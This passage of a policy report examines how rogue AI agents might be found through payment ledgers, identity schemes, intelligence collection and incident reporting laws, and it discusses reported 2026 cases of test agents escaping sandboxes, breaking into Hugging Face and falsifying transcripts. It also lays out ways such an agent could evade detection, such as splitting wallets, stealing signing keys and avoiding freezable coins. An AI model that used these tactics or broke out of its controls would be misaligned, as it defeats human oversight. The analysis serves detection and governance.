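The facilitator never holds the money, as Cloudflare explains, so it can block a payment but cannot seize the money. Coinbase, which runs the most prominent facilitator, checks both wallets against sanctions lists and for other signs of risk before each payment. A new wallet that had earned its money from programming jobs would probably pass. If it failed, the agent could look for a seller that used a different facilitator, since anyone may run one.

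Circle has more power, because it can freeze the USDC in a wallet. It generally does this when a court or government orders it to, so somebody would first have to identify the wallet and report it to an authority. TFTC, a pro-Bitcoin site, criticizes x402 payments on Coinbase's Base network for depending on two trusted companies, but that dependence would help anyone trying to stop a rogue agent. An agent that expected a freeze could keep its savings in a cryptocurrency that has no issuer and convert to USDC only what it needed.

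### How much of the traffic comes from agents

Chainalysis counted more than 100 million "agentic" transactions on Base in about nine months, according to Crowdfund Insider's *Chainalysis Shares Insights on Agentic Payments Reaching Key Milestone*. Two other studies suggest that agents made only a small share of them.

Ling and colleagues examined 136.7 million x402 payments on Base, worth $44.1 million, from September 2025 to June 2026. In 21% of them, a wallet paid itself or the money moved in a closed loop. Another 64% were between addresses in a linked group, which isn't evidence that anyone bought anything, though some of these may be a wallet company's internal bookkeeping. Inflating the count is cheap because the network fees for all 136.7 million payments came to only about $356,000, and the facilitators paid them.

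Hodge began with $52.7 million of payments on three networks. He removed self-payments, bulk flows and sellers with fewer than ten buyers, which left $25.6 million. Under his loose test, a payer might be an agent if its payments averaged less than a dollar and varied in size. His strict test also required months of activity, and either an entry in a public agent registry or payments to more than one seller. Payers that passed the strict test accounted for 0.6% of the remaining money, or roughly $150,000, and those that passed the loose test accounted for 7.5%, or roughly $1.9 million.

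A self-sustaining agent could easily fail both tests. If it paid $480 a day for a GPU server, its average payment would be too large. If it paid a model provider the same price for every request, it would look like a script. Hodge acknowledges this weakness.

An agent that did pass would be conspicuous. Hodge puts the total spending of apparent agents at only $5,000 to $11,000 a month. A very active agent that spent $75 a day on a hosted model would spend about $2,250 a month, between a fifth and nearly half of that total. It could hide by dividing its spending among many wallets, but the transfers funding those wallets would also be on the ledger.

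Blockchain analytics firms could search for wallets that pay for little besides hosting and models, much like the search suggested for banks. They have the labels to do this, and they could publish the results because they are not bound by a bank's duty of secrecy. The search would miss payments to hosts that accept only cards. There is no public sign that any firm has tried it.

The ledger would be much more useful once somebody had found the agent in another way. A suspicious host could give an analytics firm the address of the wallet that paid the agent's bill, and US law generally allows this. The firm could then trace the wallet's payments back to its first day, even if victims had long since deleted their logs. The payments might reveal the agent's other hosts, its customers and any wallets it had set up for copies of itself.

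### Schemes for identifying agents

The ledger doesn't show what kind of payer signed a transaction, so several groups have designed ways for agents to identify themselves. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan et al., 2024) is one of the broadest proposals and predates most of the commercial schemes.

| Scheme | How it works | Who vouches for the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Web Bot Auth, a proposed internet standard | The operator publishes a public key and signs the agent's web requests with the matching private key | The operator |
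| Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol | A shopping agent signs its requests in a similar way, and the shop checks that Visa has approved it | Visa |
| AP2, led by Google | The user signs a "mandate" that states what the agent may buy | The user |
| ERC-8004 | Somebody registers the agent on a blockchain, with a link to a file describing it, and others can post reviews | Nobody, since anyone can register |
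| Agent IDs, as Chan and co-authors propose | Each running copy of an AI system has an ID, linked to facts such as who deployed it and its past incidents | The deployer, possibly with outside certification |

A valid signature shows who is vouching for an agent but not whether the agent is following its instructions. AP2 comes closest to checking that, because a payment firm can compare a purchase with the user's mandate. The firm could easily see, for example, that an agent authorised to buy a pair of shoes was trying to rent a server. But a rogue agent spending its own money could try to pose as the user and sign its own mandate.

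*Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) argues that an identity should tie together an agent's operator, model version, wallet, permitted tasks and past behaviour. An ERC-8004 entry can include much of this, but whoever registers the agent supplies this information. The entry is also a transferable token, so a rogue agent might buy an established identity.

ERC-8004 is the easiest of these schemes to measure, because its registrations are public. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) found more than 170,000 registrations on three blockchains by 13 May 2026. Only 3% of those on Ethereum, 4% on BNB Smart Chain and 15% on Base had a valid description file and a working service, which comes to about 12,000 agents. The paper also flagged between 59% and 91% of reviewers, depending on the blockchain, as part of coordinated groups of fake accounts. The median cost of faking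 or ruining a reputation was under six cents.

*The Web4 Agent Economy* (Jin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports 386,665 registrations on 26 networks by 3 August. The two totals do not give a reliable growth rate, because the later study covers more networks and seems to count differently. Its figure for Base is about 10,000 lower than the May figure.

Outsiders cannot count signed web requests in the same way. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent signs its requests, and Cloudflare, which handles traffic for a large share of websites, checks such signatures. No public register shows what share of agents sign their requests. Chan and co-authors' agent IDs remain a proposal.

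### Searching among unsigned agents

Supporters of these schemes might hope that once honest agents identify themselves, a rogue agent will stand out. An invented population of 10,000 agents shows how far that would go. One agent is rogue and has no signature, and 90% of the other 9,999 sign their requests. About 1,000 honest agents remain unsigned, so the chance that any particular unsigned agent is the rogue is

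1 / (1 + 9,999 × 0.1) ≈ 0.1%.

The search has narrowed from one in 10,000 to about one in 1,000, but it has not identified anything. Higher adoption would help:

| Share of honest agents that sign | Honest agents left unsigned | Chance that an unsigned agent is the rogue |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9,999 | 0.01% |
| 90% | About 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 99% | About 100 | 1% |
| 99.9% | About 10 | 9% |

A manual search would be practical in the last row, but the example assumes that an observer has a complete list of agents and can tell them from ordinary scripts. If the unsigned group also contained 100,000 scripts, the chance would fall to about one in 100,000 whatever the honest agents did.

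A rogue agent may also have a valid signature. It could steal an operator's signing key, much as OpenAI's agents used stolen credentials to enter Hugging Face, or persuade or pay somebody to register it. If there is a 30% chance that it has obtained a signature, a search of unsigned agents will miss it 30% of the time, however many honest agents sign. That chance would probably grow with adoption, because a signature becomes more valuable as more sites refuse unsigned visitors.

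A stolen key gives investigators a lead, because the rightful owner can look for requests they did not make, cancel the key and warn the sites that accepted it. When a willing person has registered the agent, however, all the checks succeed, and investigators have no reason to question that person until the agent does something alarming.

Unsigned status is more useful when combined with other evidence. Suppose the rogue spends nearly all its income on servers and models, and only 1% of the unsigned honest agents do the same. An analyst who searched for both features would be left with about ten honest agents and the rogue. No single company is likely to have all the data for this search, because website operators see the signatures and analytics firms hold the payment labels.

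Sites could also use the schemes to keep rogue agents out without identifying them. Chan and co-authors suggested in another 2024 paper, *Visibility into AI Agents*, that companies providing computing power or online services could require agents to have identifiers. At 90% adoption, a seller that refused unsigned agents would turn away about 1,000 honest customers for each rogue agent, and would have no particular reason to report the refusals.

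### Signing a developer's test traffic

Signatures would help more with rogue agents that still run on their developer's systems, as all the agents in the 2026 disclosures apparently did. If the OpenAI proxy that the DseWiki agents apparently used had signed every request, the agents could not have removed the signatures. Leitner, who hosts the wiki, could have traced the first edits to OpenAI in May if his server had recorded the signatures and he had known to check them. The researchers who found the posts in August would not have had to rely on circumstantial evidence.

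This would take a developer little effort, but it has drawbacks. Websites might block signed test agents or treat them differently from people, which would spoil some tests. Each signature would also be evidence against the developer if an agent did damage, so a company worried about lawsuits might leave its test traffic unsigned. And an agent that found another way onto the internet, as the ExploitGym agents did through OpenAI's package store, might bypass the proxy that adds the signatures.

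## Intelligence agencies: collection, secrecy and chosen disclosure

Website operators, banks and blockchain firms each see one part of what an AI agent does. An intelligence agency can collect from many such places at once, including some that would never cooperate with it. As far as public sources show, no agency has announced finding a rogue AI agent through its own collection, so outsiders have to use agencies' known powers to infer what they could see.

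### What signals intelligence could add

The NSA is the main US agency for signals intelligence, which means intercepting other people's communications and electronic data. Its stated mission also includes cybersecurity and enabling "computer network operations", a term that includes breaking into foreign computers. These powers could give it three kinds of evidence that no company has.

| What an agency could collect | What it might learn about an agent | What could get in the way |
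|---|---|---|
| Traffic between providers and across borders | That servers at several companies belong together, and where the agent goes when a host removes it | Encryption hides the content, and the traffic looks like other software's |
| Files on a bulletproof host's machines | The agent's prompts, notes and model | The agency must have chosen that host and know what to look for |
| A foreign laboratory's internal messages | That the laboratory has lost control of an agent, and what it had told the agent to do | Staff may not have noticed, or may discuss it only in person |

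The laboratory's messages would probably be the most valuable, because its staff would already have recognised the agent and worked out which model it ran. The agency would only have to read their conclusions. With the other two kinds of evidence, the agency would have to recognise the agent on its own.

Agencies have had this sort of access to hackers. Dutch journalists reported in 2018 that their country's intelligence service had spent a long time inside the network of Cozy Bear, a Russian hacking group, and had watched its members through a security camera. But that operation had a known target, and no agency would target a self-sustaining AI agent until someone suspected it existed.

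The NSA also sees least inside the United States, where the law generally bars it from targeting anyone without a court order. Paul Nakasone, then its director, told senators in 2021 that foreign hackers were using American servers because his agency could not watch them there. A private security firm, FireEye, had discovered the best-known of those intrusions, the SolarWinds hack, after the hackers had spent months inside government networks. The NSA would have the same difficulty watching an AI agent that escaped from an American laboratory and rented American servers, and the FBI would be more likely to investigate it.

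Agencies can also miss agents abroad. According to TechRadar, OpenAI told Australia about the intrusion into the country's Medicare portal 84 days after it happened. Australia has its own signals intelligence agency and shares intelligence with the NSA. Either agency would have had good reason to warn the portal's managers at once, so the delay suggests that neither had recognised the intrusion.

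### The NSA's Super Intelligence Security Center

In September 2023 Nakasone announced an AI security center inside the NSA's Cybersecurity Collaboration Center, which works with private companies, according to the Associated Press' *National Security Agency is starting an artificial intelligence security center* (2023). The NSA's website now has the Super Intelligence Security Center in its place, which appears to be the same body renamed to use the administration's preferred term.

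The NSA helped write the October guidance on control incidents, which calls for developers to share incidents and near-misses with the agency voluntarily. In its press release on the guidance, the NSA (2026) addresses people who defend computer networks, especially the networks of the military, its contractors and the AI industry, and does not mention any search for agents on the internet.

The press release also describes a control incident more narrowly than the guidance does, as significant actions "with real-world impacts that are outside of the user's intent". A developer that read only the press release might leave out an agent that broke its rules on the company's own network, as OpenAI's agents did for weeks before they reached Hugging Face.

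The center also helps the government use AI. It provides most of the technical expertise for a task force that is preparing commercial models for the NSA's and the Pentagon's most secret systems, according to The Decoder's *US Cyber Command races to deploy AI on top-secret networks*, which cites Politico. By May 2026 the NSA was also reportedly testing Anthropic's Mythos model (Expansión, *Trump impone el "filtro" del gobierno*, 2026).

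This work should make the NSA better at recognising what a frontier model can do on its own, but it also gives the agency a reason to protect the reputation of models it relies on. Both effects could grow. MeriTalk reports that a bill introduced in November would require developers to give the NSA access to powerful models before release, whereas a June executive order made such access voluntary. The NSA was also reorganising around new mission centers, including one for AI, which ExecutiveBiz's *How Intelligence Agencies Are Changing to Embrace AI* (2026) expected to be fully running in January 2027.

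### Why an agency might keep a sighting or publish it

Suppose the NSA is reading a foreign AI laboratory's messages and learns that one of the laboratory's AI agents escaped three weeks ago and that the laboratory has told nobody. The AI agent is renting servers in a third country and has broken into twelve companies, two of them American.

The NSA would first want to protect its source. If it published details that only the laboratory's staff knew, they would realise that somebody was reading their messages and change their systems. The agency would then lose its best chance of hearing about the next escape, along with everything else it was learning from the laboratory.

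The agency might also want to watch the agent for a while. An agent that can get past identity checks and stay online for weeks has skills that the NSA's own hackers could use, and its behaviour would show how advanced the rival's models were. Some officials might also worry that disclosure would cause panic or lead to questions about why they had waited.

The companies have the best claim to be told, since they could change their passwords and remove the agent that day. Publicity could also help the government by embarrassing the rival state into shutting the agent down, and it would give officials who want compulsory testing of AI models a powerful example. Officials who oppose new rules would have an incentive to keep the case secret. President Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times'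 *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

Together, these incentives favour publishing a rival's failures over an American company's. If agencies began announcing rogue AI agents and most were foreign, that would not show that foreign laboratories lost control more often.

### The nearest precedent: software flaws

The US government has a procedure for a similar choice. When an agency discovers a software flaw that the maker doesn't know about, it can tell the maker or keep the flaw secret and use it for hacking. The White House published the rules for this decision, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, in November 2017.

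An agency submits the flaw to a secretariat run by the NSA. Other agencies, including the Commerce Department and Homeland Security, then have five business days to say whether they have an interest in it. A board of their representatives weighs the flaw's value for intelligence against how many people use the product and how likely others are to find the flaw. If the board keeps a flaw secret, it reconsiders the decision every year. It can also choose an option between secrecy and full disclosure, such as advising people how to protect themselves without describing the flaw.

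The process covers software flaws, so it would not cover the rogue agent in the hypothetical case, but it might cover a flaw the agent used. If the agent had found a new one in a program the twelve companies used, the board could tell the program's maker. The companies would then get a corrected version, but nobody outside the government would learn that an agent had been using the flaw.

Congress or the White House could set up a similar board for sightings of agents. Its main benefit would be to give agencies that defend the public a formal say, so that the NSA did not decide alone. The timetable would have to be much shorter because, unlike a flaw, an agent can enter another company or copy itself to another server while officials discuss it. An annual review would be useless, and even five business days might be too long.

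The record of the existing process is hard to judge from outside. In its first public figures, the government reported disclosing 39 flaws in fiscal year 2023, ten of which it had earlier decided to keep secret, but it did not say how many it was still keeping. The NSA reportedly used one Windows flaw for more than five years before somebody stole EternalBlue, the tool that exploited it. In 2017 the WannaCry attackers used the same flaw to disable computers around the world, including many in British hospitals. An agency studying a rogue agent would take a similar risk with other people's systems.

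### What the classification rules forbid

Executive Order 13526, which President Obama issued in 2009, sets the rules for classifying information. The information must be under the government's control and belong to a listed category, such as intelligence sources and methods or foreign relations. An official must also be able to identify or describe the damage that disclosure could do to national security. If there is significant doubt about whether the information needs to be classified, the official should not classify it.

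The NSA could easily meet these conditions in the invented case, because the report would reveal that it was reading the laboratory's messages. But section 1.7 of the order forbids classifying information to hide lawbreaking, inefficiency or administrative error, or to prevent embarrassment to a person, organisation or agency. If analysts had left the messages unread for two weeks, the NSA could not classify the sighting to hide that mistake. Nor could it do so merely to spare an American developer bad publicity. Fear of public panic is not one of the order's categories of classifiable information, though an official might argue that panic would damage national security in some specific way.

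The ban is weak in practice because it depends on motive. A document that would expose both a source and an error can lawfully stay secret to protect the source. Officials with access to the document can challenge its classification internally. Outsiders can sue for records under the Freedom of Information Act, but courts usually defer to agencies on national security. The order also lets an agency refuse to confirm that a record exists when its existence is itself classified.

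The order doesn't apply to what a company discovers for itself. If one of the twelve victims recognised the agent in its own logs, the company could publish its findings even if the NSA had a secret file on the same agent. The order also lets senior officials release properly classified information when they judge that the public interest outweighs the damage from disclosure.

### The duty to warn

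US intelligence agencies do have one duty to warn victims, set out in Intelligence Community Directive 191 (2015). An agency with credible and specific information about an impending threat must warn the intended victim, whether American or foreign, or those responsible for protecting them. In March 2024 the United States warned Russia of a planned attack on a large gathering in Moscow, about two weeks before gunmen killed more than 140 people at a concert hall there.

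The directive covers only intentional killing, serious bodily injury and kidnapping. The agent in the invented case has stolen data and computing power, so the directive would not require the NSA to warn any of the twelve companies. The NSA could still warn them, perhaps through the FBI, which often notifies victims of hacking without explaining how it knows.

An attack on a hospital would be a harder case, because the directive was written for threats by people who mean to kill or injure. An agent that took over the hospital's servers for their computing power could endanger patients without aiming to hurt anyone. It would still be sensible to read the directive as requiring a warning, since agencies should resolve doubts in favour of informing the victim. But an agency can waive the duty if a warning would endanger its sources or methods, which is the NSA's difficulty in the invented case.

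Extending the directive to serious damage to computer systems would close part of this gap, but it would also produce many warnings about ordinary hacking unless the threshold were high. A narrower rule could cover agents that appear to have no operator, because the police would have nobody to arrest and removing the agent may depend on its victims.

### What made the Ukraine warnings believable

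Governments sometimes release secrets on purpose. From late 2021, the United States and Britain published intelligence findings about Russia's plans to invade Ukraine. In early December, American officials gave reporters satellite photographs and an assessment that Russia was planning an offensive with up to 175,000 troops. In early 2022 they described Russian plots to stage a pretext for war. Russia denied the claims until it invaded on 24 February 2022.

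Many people had reason to doubt the warnings, since American intelligence had been badly wrong about Iraq's weapons in 2003. The French and German governments were sceptical that a full invasion was coming. The warnings gained credibility mainly because outsiders could check part of the story. Commercial satellites photographed the troops, and people near the border posted videos of military convoys. The claims were also specific enough that the officials who made them would have looked foolish if no invasion had followed within weeks.

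The claims about staged pretexts were less convincing at the time. In February, a State Department spokesman announced that Russia planned to film a fake attack. When an Associated Press reporter asked for evidence, the spokesman offered little beyond the announcement.

An agency announcing a rogue agent would have the same problem, because satellites can't photograph one. It could instead publish server addresses, dates and fragments of the agent's code. Hosting companies could compare the addresses with their accounts, victims could search their logs, and developers could check the code against their tests. Publishing these details need not reveal the agency's source if it could plausibly have found them on an infected machine. If the agency said only that a rival had lost control of an agent, its claim would deserve much less trust.

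### How to read a claim, or silence

Official statements can also conflict because officials know different things. On 17 November 2026 the NSA's internal network for classified communications went down. The agency blamed "temporary degradation during scheduled routine maintenance". Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, blamed a software patch for flaws in PHP, a web programming language, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *NSA internal network used to share classified information faces an outage*.

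Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin gave a more dramatic account of that week's failures, which also affected airlines and banks. He said an industry expert, whom he did not name, had told him "I believe that it's the SI" (Richman and Worcester, 2026, *NSA’s internal communications system goes down*). The expert's theory was that AI programs were changing code faster than the systems around them could handle.

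The first two explanations are compatible, since maintenance often includes patching. Clayton's can be checked against the trouble other organisations had with the same patch. Mullin's was news because it came from a cabinet secretary, but it was a second-hand guess, not evidence. Even if it were right, it would describe a botched repair, which need not involve an agent breaking its rules.

An agency's statements sometimes differ because they are meant for different audiences. In December the NSA told government agencies that new AI discoveries and advances in quantum computing were a "significant threat" to encryption. CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* also quotes a joint statement by the NSA and two other government bodies that recent AI advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". Both can be true, because the NSA was urging agencies to replace vulnerable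 systems before the danger became immediate. Someone who saw only one of the statements would have been too alarmed or not alarmed enough.

Silence reveals very little. As an invented example, suppose that an outsider thinks there is a 10% chance that an agency has seen a self-sustaining agent, and that an agency with such a sighting would publish it within a year 20% of the time. After a year without an announcement, the chance that an agency has seen one is

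(0.10 × 0.80) / (0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90) ≈ 8%.

If agencies published 90% of their sightings, the same silence would reduce the chance to about 1%, but the rules on classification and warning give no reason to expect a publication rate close to that.

### The US-China incident channel

Governments can also share information with each other that they keep from the public. On 25 September 2026, after a summit in Washington, the White House announced that the United States and China would set up "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". China's version of the announcement refers to "AI incidents" but is otherwise nearly the same (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026).

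The Los Angeles Times article *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) traces the idea to a 2023 meeting near San Francisco. At follow-up talks in Switzerland the next year, the Chinese delegation treated American worries about runaway AI as academic and turned the discussion to export controls. Alarm over Mythos in both governments revived the idea in the spring of 2026.

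Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that the channel would let each side alert the other directly to serious incidents. A week later, it was still unclear from public statements who would staff it or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for closer communication on AI safety risks, Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports. Bessent afterwards stressed an agreement to keep humans involved in military decisions, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). By the end of November, there was no public sign that either government had used the channel.

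Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that one likely reason to use the channel would be an agent breaking into websites or other online systems in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected a higher threshold, such as an accidental attack that shut down a hospital. Most of the break-ins that developers disclosed in 2026 would not have met Chan's threshold.

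Triolo also pointed out that each government would first need to make its own AI companies report serious incidents. Otherwise it could pass on only what companies volunteered or its spies had found. The spies' findings would be awkward to share. If the NSA learned from intercepted messages that a Chinese laboratory had lost control of an AI agent, telling Beijing would reveal the interception to the government the NSA was spying on.

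The channel is better suited to a government admitting an accident by one of its own companies. If an American developer's agent broke into a Chinese power company, Beijing might mistake the break-in for an attack by the US government. Washington could quickly send a message naming the developer, listing the agent's servers and explaining how to cut it off. Chinese officials could check those details against the power company's logs, and would have less reason to retaliate if the details matched.

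## Incident reporting laws tested on the 2026 incidents

Governments can warn each other about a rogue agent only if somebody reports it to them. California was the first US state to make AI developers report serious incidents. Its law, SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026, about six months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. But the law did not require OpenAI to report the break-in, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*.

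### What five laws require

New York has passed a similar law, the RAISE Act, and the EU's AI Act also has a reporting duty. The EU's NIS2 directive and the US Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) are general cybersecurity laws that could also apply. CIRCIA's final rule is not out yet, so the table uses the 2024 draft.

| Law | Who must report | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | What becomes public |
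|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Developers of frontier (very large) models | A "critical safety incident" | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | California's Office of Emergency Services; in urgent cases, the police or another suitable authority | A yearly anonymised summary, from 2027 |
| RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Developers of frontier models | Much the same as in California | 72 hours from a reasonable belief; 24 hours in urgent cases | A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services | A yearly anonymised summary, from 2028 |
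| EU AI Act | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" | A "serious incident" | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under a voluntary code | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Nothing routinely |
| NIS2 | Mostly medium-sized and large organisations in listed sectors | A "significant incident" affecting their services | 24 hours for a warning, 72 for a fuller notice, a month for a final report | A national cybersecurity authority or response team | Only what the authority decides to release |
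| CIRCIA, as proposed | Mostly larger organisations in 16 critical sectors | A "substantial" cyber incident, or a ransom payment | 72 hours from a reasonable belief; 24 hours after a ransom payment | CISA | Anonymised summaries |

The three AI laws apply to the companies that make models, and the two cyber laws mostly to victims. SB 53 exempts individual reports from California's public records law, but the state may pass them to the federal government.

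### California's four kinds of incident

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

1. Somebody gets unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (its parameters), changes them or copies them out, and death or bodily injury results.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
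4. A frontier model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. This does not count during an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior".

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve certain conduct, such as a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight or a model evading its developer's control.

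Nobody has reported an injury from the Hugging Face break-in, and Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) notes that no incident the leading laboratories have disclosed caused $1 billion in damage. The break-in therefore does not fit any of the first three kinds of incident.

The law excludes some evaluations, but only for the fourth kind of incident, and only if they were meant to get a model to deceive its developer. KQED reports that the law expressly excludes the type of evaluation OpenAI was running, but the exclusion may not cover it, because ExploitGym tested whether models could hack.

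California would then have to show that the agents had deceived OpenAI. The falsified transcripts that METR found are some evidence of this, but the falsification was small in scale. Showing that the deception materially increased the risk of a catastrophe would be even harder. OpenAI could reasonably conclude that it had nothing to report, though KQED's explanation oversimplifies the question.

SB 53 also requires large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, to publish and follow a safety framework and to send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) sets a penalty of up to $1 million per violation for breaking that framework or failing to report an incident. A large developer that ignored its written rules about test agents could therefore face a penalty even if the result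 was not a reportable incident. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents, but the Act sets no penalty for them if they don't.

### How New York narrowed its law

The version of the RAISE Act that New York passed in 2025 had a broader reporting trigger. According to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*, it required reports of events suggesting that a model could cause critical harm, such as a model autonomously doing something a user had not requested. National Law Review also includes critical failures of technical controls. Both descriptions fit the agents that posted on DseWiki and broke into Hugging Face, although the state would still have had to link those events to a risk of critical harm.

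Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of New York's law on 27 March 2026, about six weeks before the agents' first wiki posts. According to IRMI, a loss of control counts under the law only if it causes death or bodily injury, and the law has the same clause on deception as California's, including the exclusion for evaluations.

New York kept a reporting deadline of 72 hours, compared with California's 15 days (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). According to PolicyRisk, the 72 hours start when a developer determines, or reasonably believes, that an incident has occurred, so a developer could not wait for a full investigation before reporting.

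### Europe's broader definition

Article 55 of the EU AI Act applies to general-purpose models with systemic risk. The Act presumes this risk in any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold for a frontier model. Under the Act, serious incidents include death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, and serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. They also include breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. Data protection is one of those rights, so an agent that exposed Europeans' personal data could cause a serious incident without injuring anyone.

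The EU's Code of Practice for these models, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed, sets deadlines for a first report:

| What the model was involved in | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or a model copying out its own weights | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

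The reporting period starts when the developer learns that its model was involved, and the developer need only reasonably suspect that the model caused the harm. The second category fits the Hugging Face break-in better than anything in the two state laws. But the Act's own definition of a serious incident does not mention cybersecurity breaches, so a developer could argue that it need not report a breach that causes none of the listed harms.

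The Act also excludes testing and development before a model goes on the market. That exclusion is a weak defence in the Hugging Face case, because one of the models, GPT-5.6 Sol, had apparently already been released, and because the Code's signatories commit to reporting serious incidents throughout a model's life.

### Cyber rules and the developer as victim

CISA estimates that CIRCIA would cover about 316,000 organisations, according to Mondaq's *CIRCIA Rule Advances, Bringing New Cyber Reporting Requirements Closer* (2026). CISA sent the final rule to the White House for review on 1 October. MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form as CIRCIA Rule Awaits White House* (2026) reports that the rule was still under review on 11 November and that its final provisions were unknown. National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026) gives early 2027 as the rule's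 expected effective date.

The proposed rule defines an incident as something that actually jeopardises a computer system or its information "without lawful authority". An intrusion by an agent therefore counts whether or not a person ordered it. The 2022 Act exempts good-faith testing only if the system's owner asked for it. Hugging Face had not asked OpenAI to test its servers, so the exemption would not apply, whatever OpenAI's reasons for running the agents.

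The rule might also apply to a developer whose agents attack its own network, as in the takeover of OpenAI's package store. OpenAI's responders found the takeover on 5 July. If OpenAI were a covered company and this were a substantial incident, it would have had to tell CISA by 8 July, three days before the Hugging Face break-in began. OpenAI could argue that its test agents had permission to be on its network, or that temporarily losing a package store was not substantial. Still, the general cyber rule might have led to an earlier report than any of the laws written for AI.

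### Four events under five laws

The table treats the RAISE Act and the proposed CIRCIA rule as if they had been in force all year. The fourth event is the earlier example of a self-sustaining agent running an open-weight model on a rented server, where only the hosting company sees any of its activity.

| Law | DseWiki | Hugging Face | Medicare portal | Agent on a rented server |
|---|---|---|---|---|
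| SB 53 | No: no injury, and posting messages is not obviously deception | Probably not: no injury, and the deception clause is a stretch | Probably not: no reported injury | No: the host did not develop the model |
| RAISE Act | No, for the same reasons | Probably not | Probably not | No |
| EU AI Act and Code | Unclear: the agents disrupted a site but caused no obvious serious harm | Probably, as a cybersecurity breach, within 5 days | Possibly, but the victim was outside the EU | No duty on the host |
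| NIS2 | No: a volunteer's wiki is too small | Possibly, if Hugging Face counts as an EU cloud provider | No: Australian victim | No, unless the agent disrupts the host's service |
| CIRCIA, as proposed | No: too small, and in Austria | Probably, if Hugging Face is large enough | No: Australian victim | No, unless the agent seriously harms the host |

None of the twenty answers is a clear yes. The Hugging Face incident, the most serious of the three real cases, comes closest to a yes under the laws that do not require an injury. But a CIRCIA report from Hugging Face would have described an attack by unknown agents, and CISA would have needed a matching report from OpenAI to know whose they were.

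Australia has its own rules for reporting cyber incidents and data breaches, but the Medicare portal's managers apparently did not notice the intrusion, so they could not report it. Requiring victims to report is little use in such cases. A reporting duty on the developer would matter most, and neither state law clearly imposes one.

Shorter deadlines would have changed little in the Hugging Face case, because OpenAI announced its role a day after identifying its agents. They could have mattered much more in the DseWiki case. If the OpenAI staff who apparently visited the wiki on 21 June recognised their agents, and if the episode counted as a serious cybersecurity breach, the Code's five-day deadline would have fallen on 26 June, ten weeks before the public learned of the episode. However, all these deadlines start only when a developer discovers an incident or believes one has occurred,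 so a developer that never searches its old tests may never have to report anything.

The agent on the rented server falls outside the laws for several reasons. Even if the host told the model's developer, the model might be too small for American law. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token of text. With 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, the total would be

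6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations.

That is above the EU threshold but only about a third of California's. SB 53 encourages but does not require developers to report incidents involving smaller models. The agent's bank might have to file a suspicious activity report, but none of the five laws would require the bank to report an AI incident.

Congress could require hosts to report accounts that appear to have no person behind them. Online services must already report child sexual abuse material they find, though they need not look for it. The Stored Communications Act has an exception for those reports, and Congress could add a similar one for reports about agents. It would be harder to define the accounts precisely enough that hosts did not report every customer who used automation.

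### Filings and investigations so far

As far as public sources show, no regulator or court had decided by the start of December 2026 how any of these laws applies to a rogue agent. The readings in the table are based on the legal texts, which regulators may interpret differently.

The European Commission had received a report about the German wiki by 7 September. This is the only publicly known filing that may have come under one of the laws. A company may report out of caution, so the filing does not show that the Commission considers the episode a serious incident. The Commission gained the power to fine providers of general-purpose models on 2 August, a month after the last known wiki posts.

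OpenAI told Bloomberg that it had been in contact with law enforcement and other authorities about Hugging Face, according to KQED. It is not clear whether that included a report under SB 53. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has announced an investigation into the break-in, Mission Local reports. Only he can seek penalties under SB 53, but he might also be considering other laws or his agreement with OpenAI over its change into a for-profit company.

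California's first yearly summary will be hard to interpret. If it lists no incidents, developers may have had none that met the definition, or they may have failed to report some. It would help if the Office of Emergency Services also counted the reports that fell short of the definition.

### What employees and the public can report

Because the filings are secret, employees are a more important source. SB 53 protects "covered employees", those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Their employer may not punish them for reporting to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. They need reasonable cause to believe either that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger resulting from a catastrophic risk, or that the developer has broken the Act.

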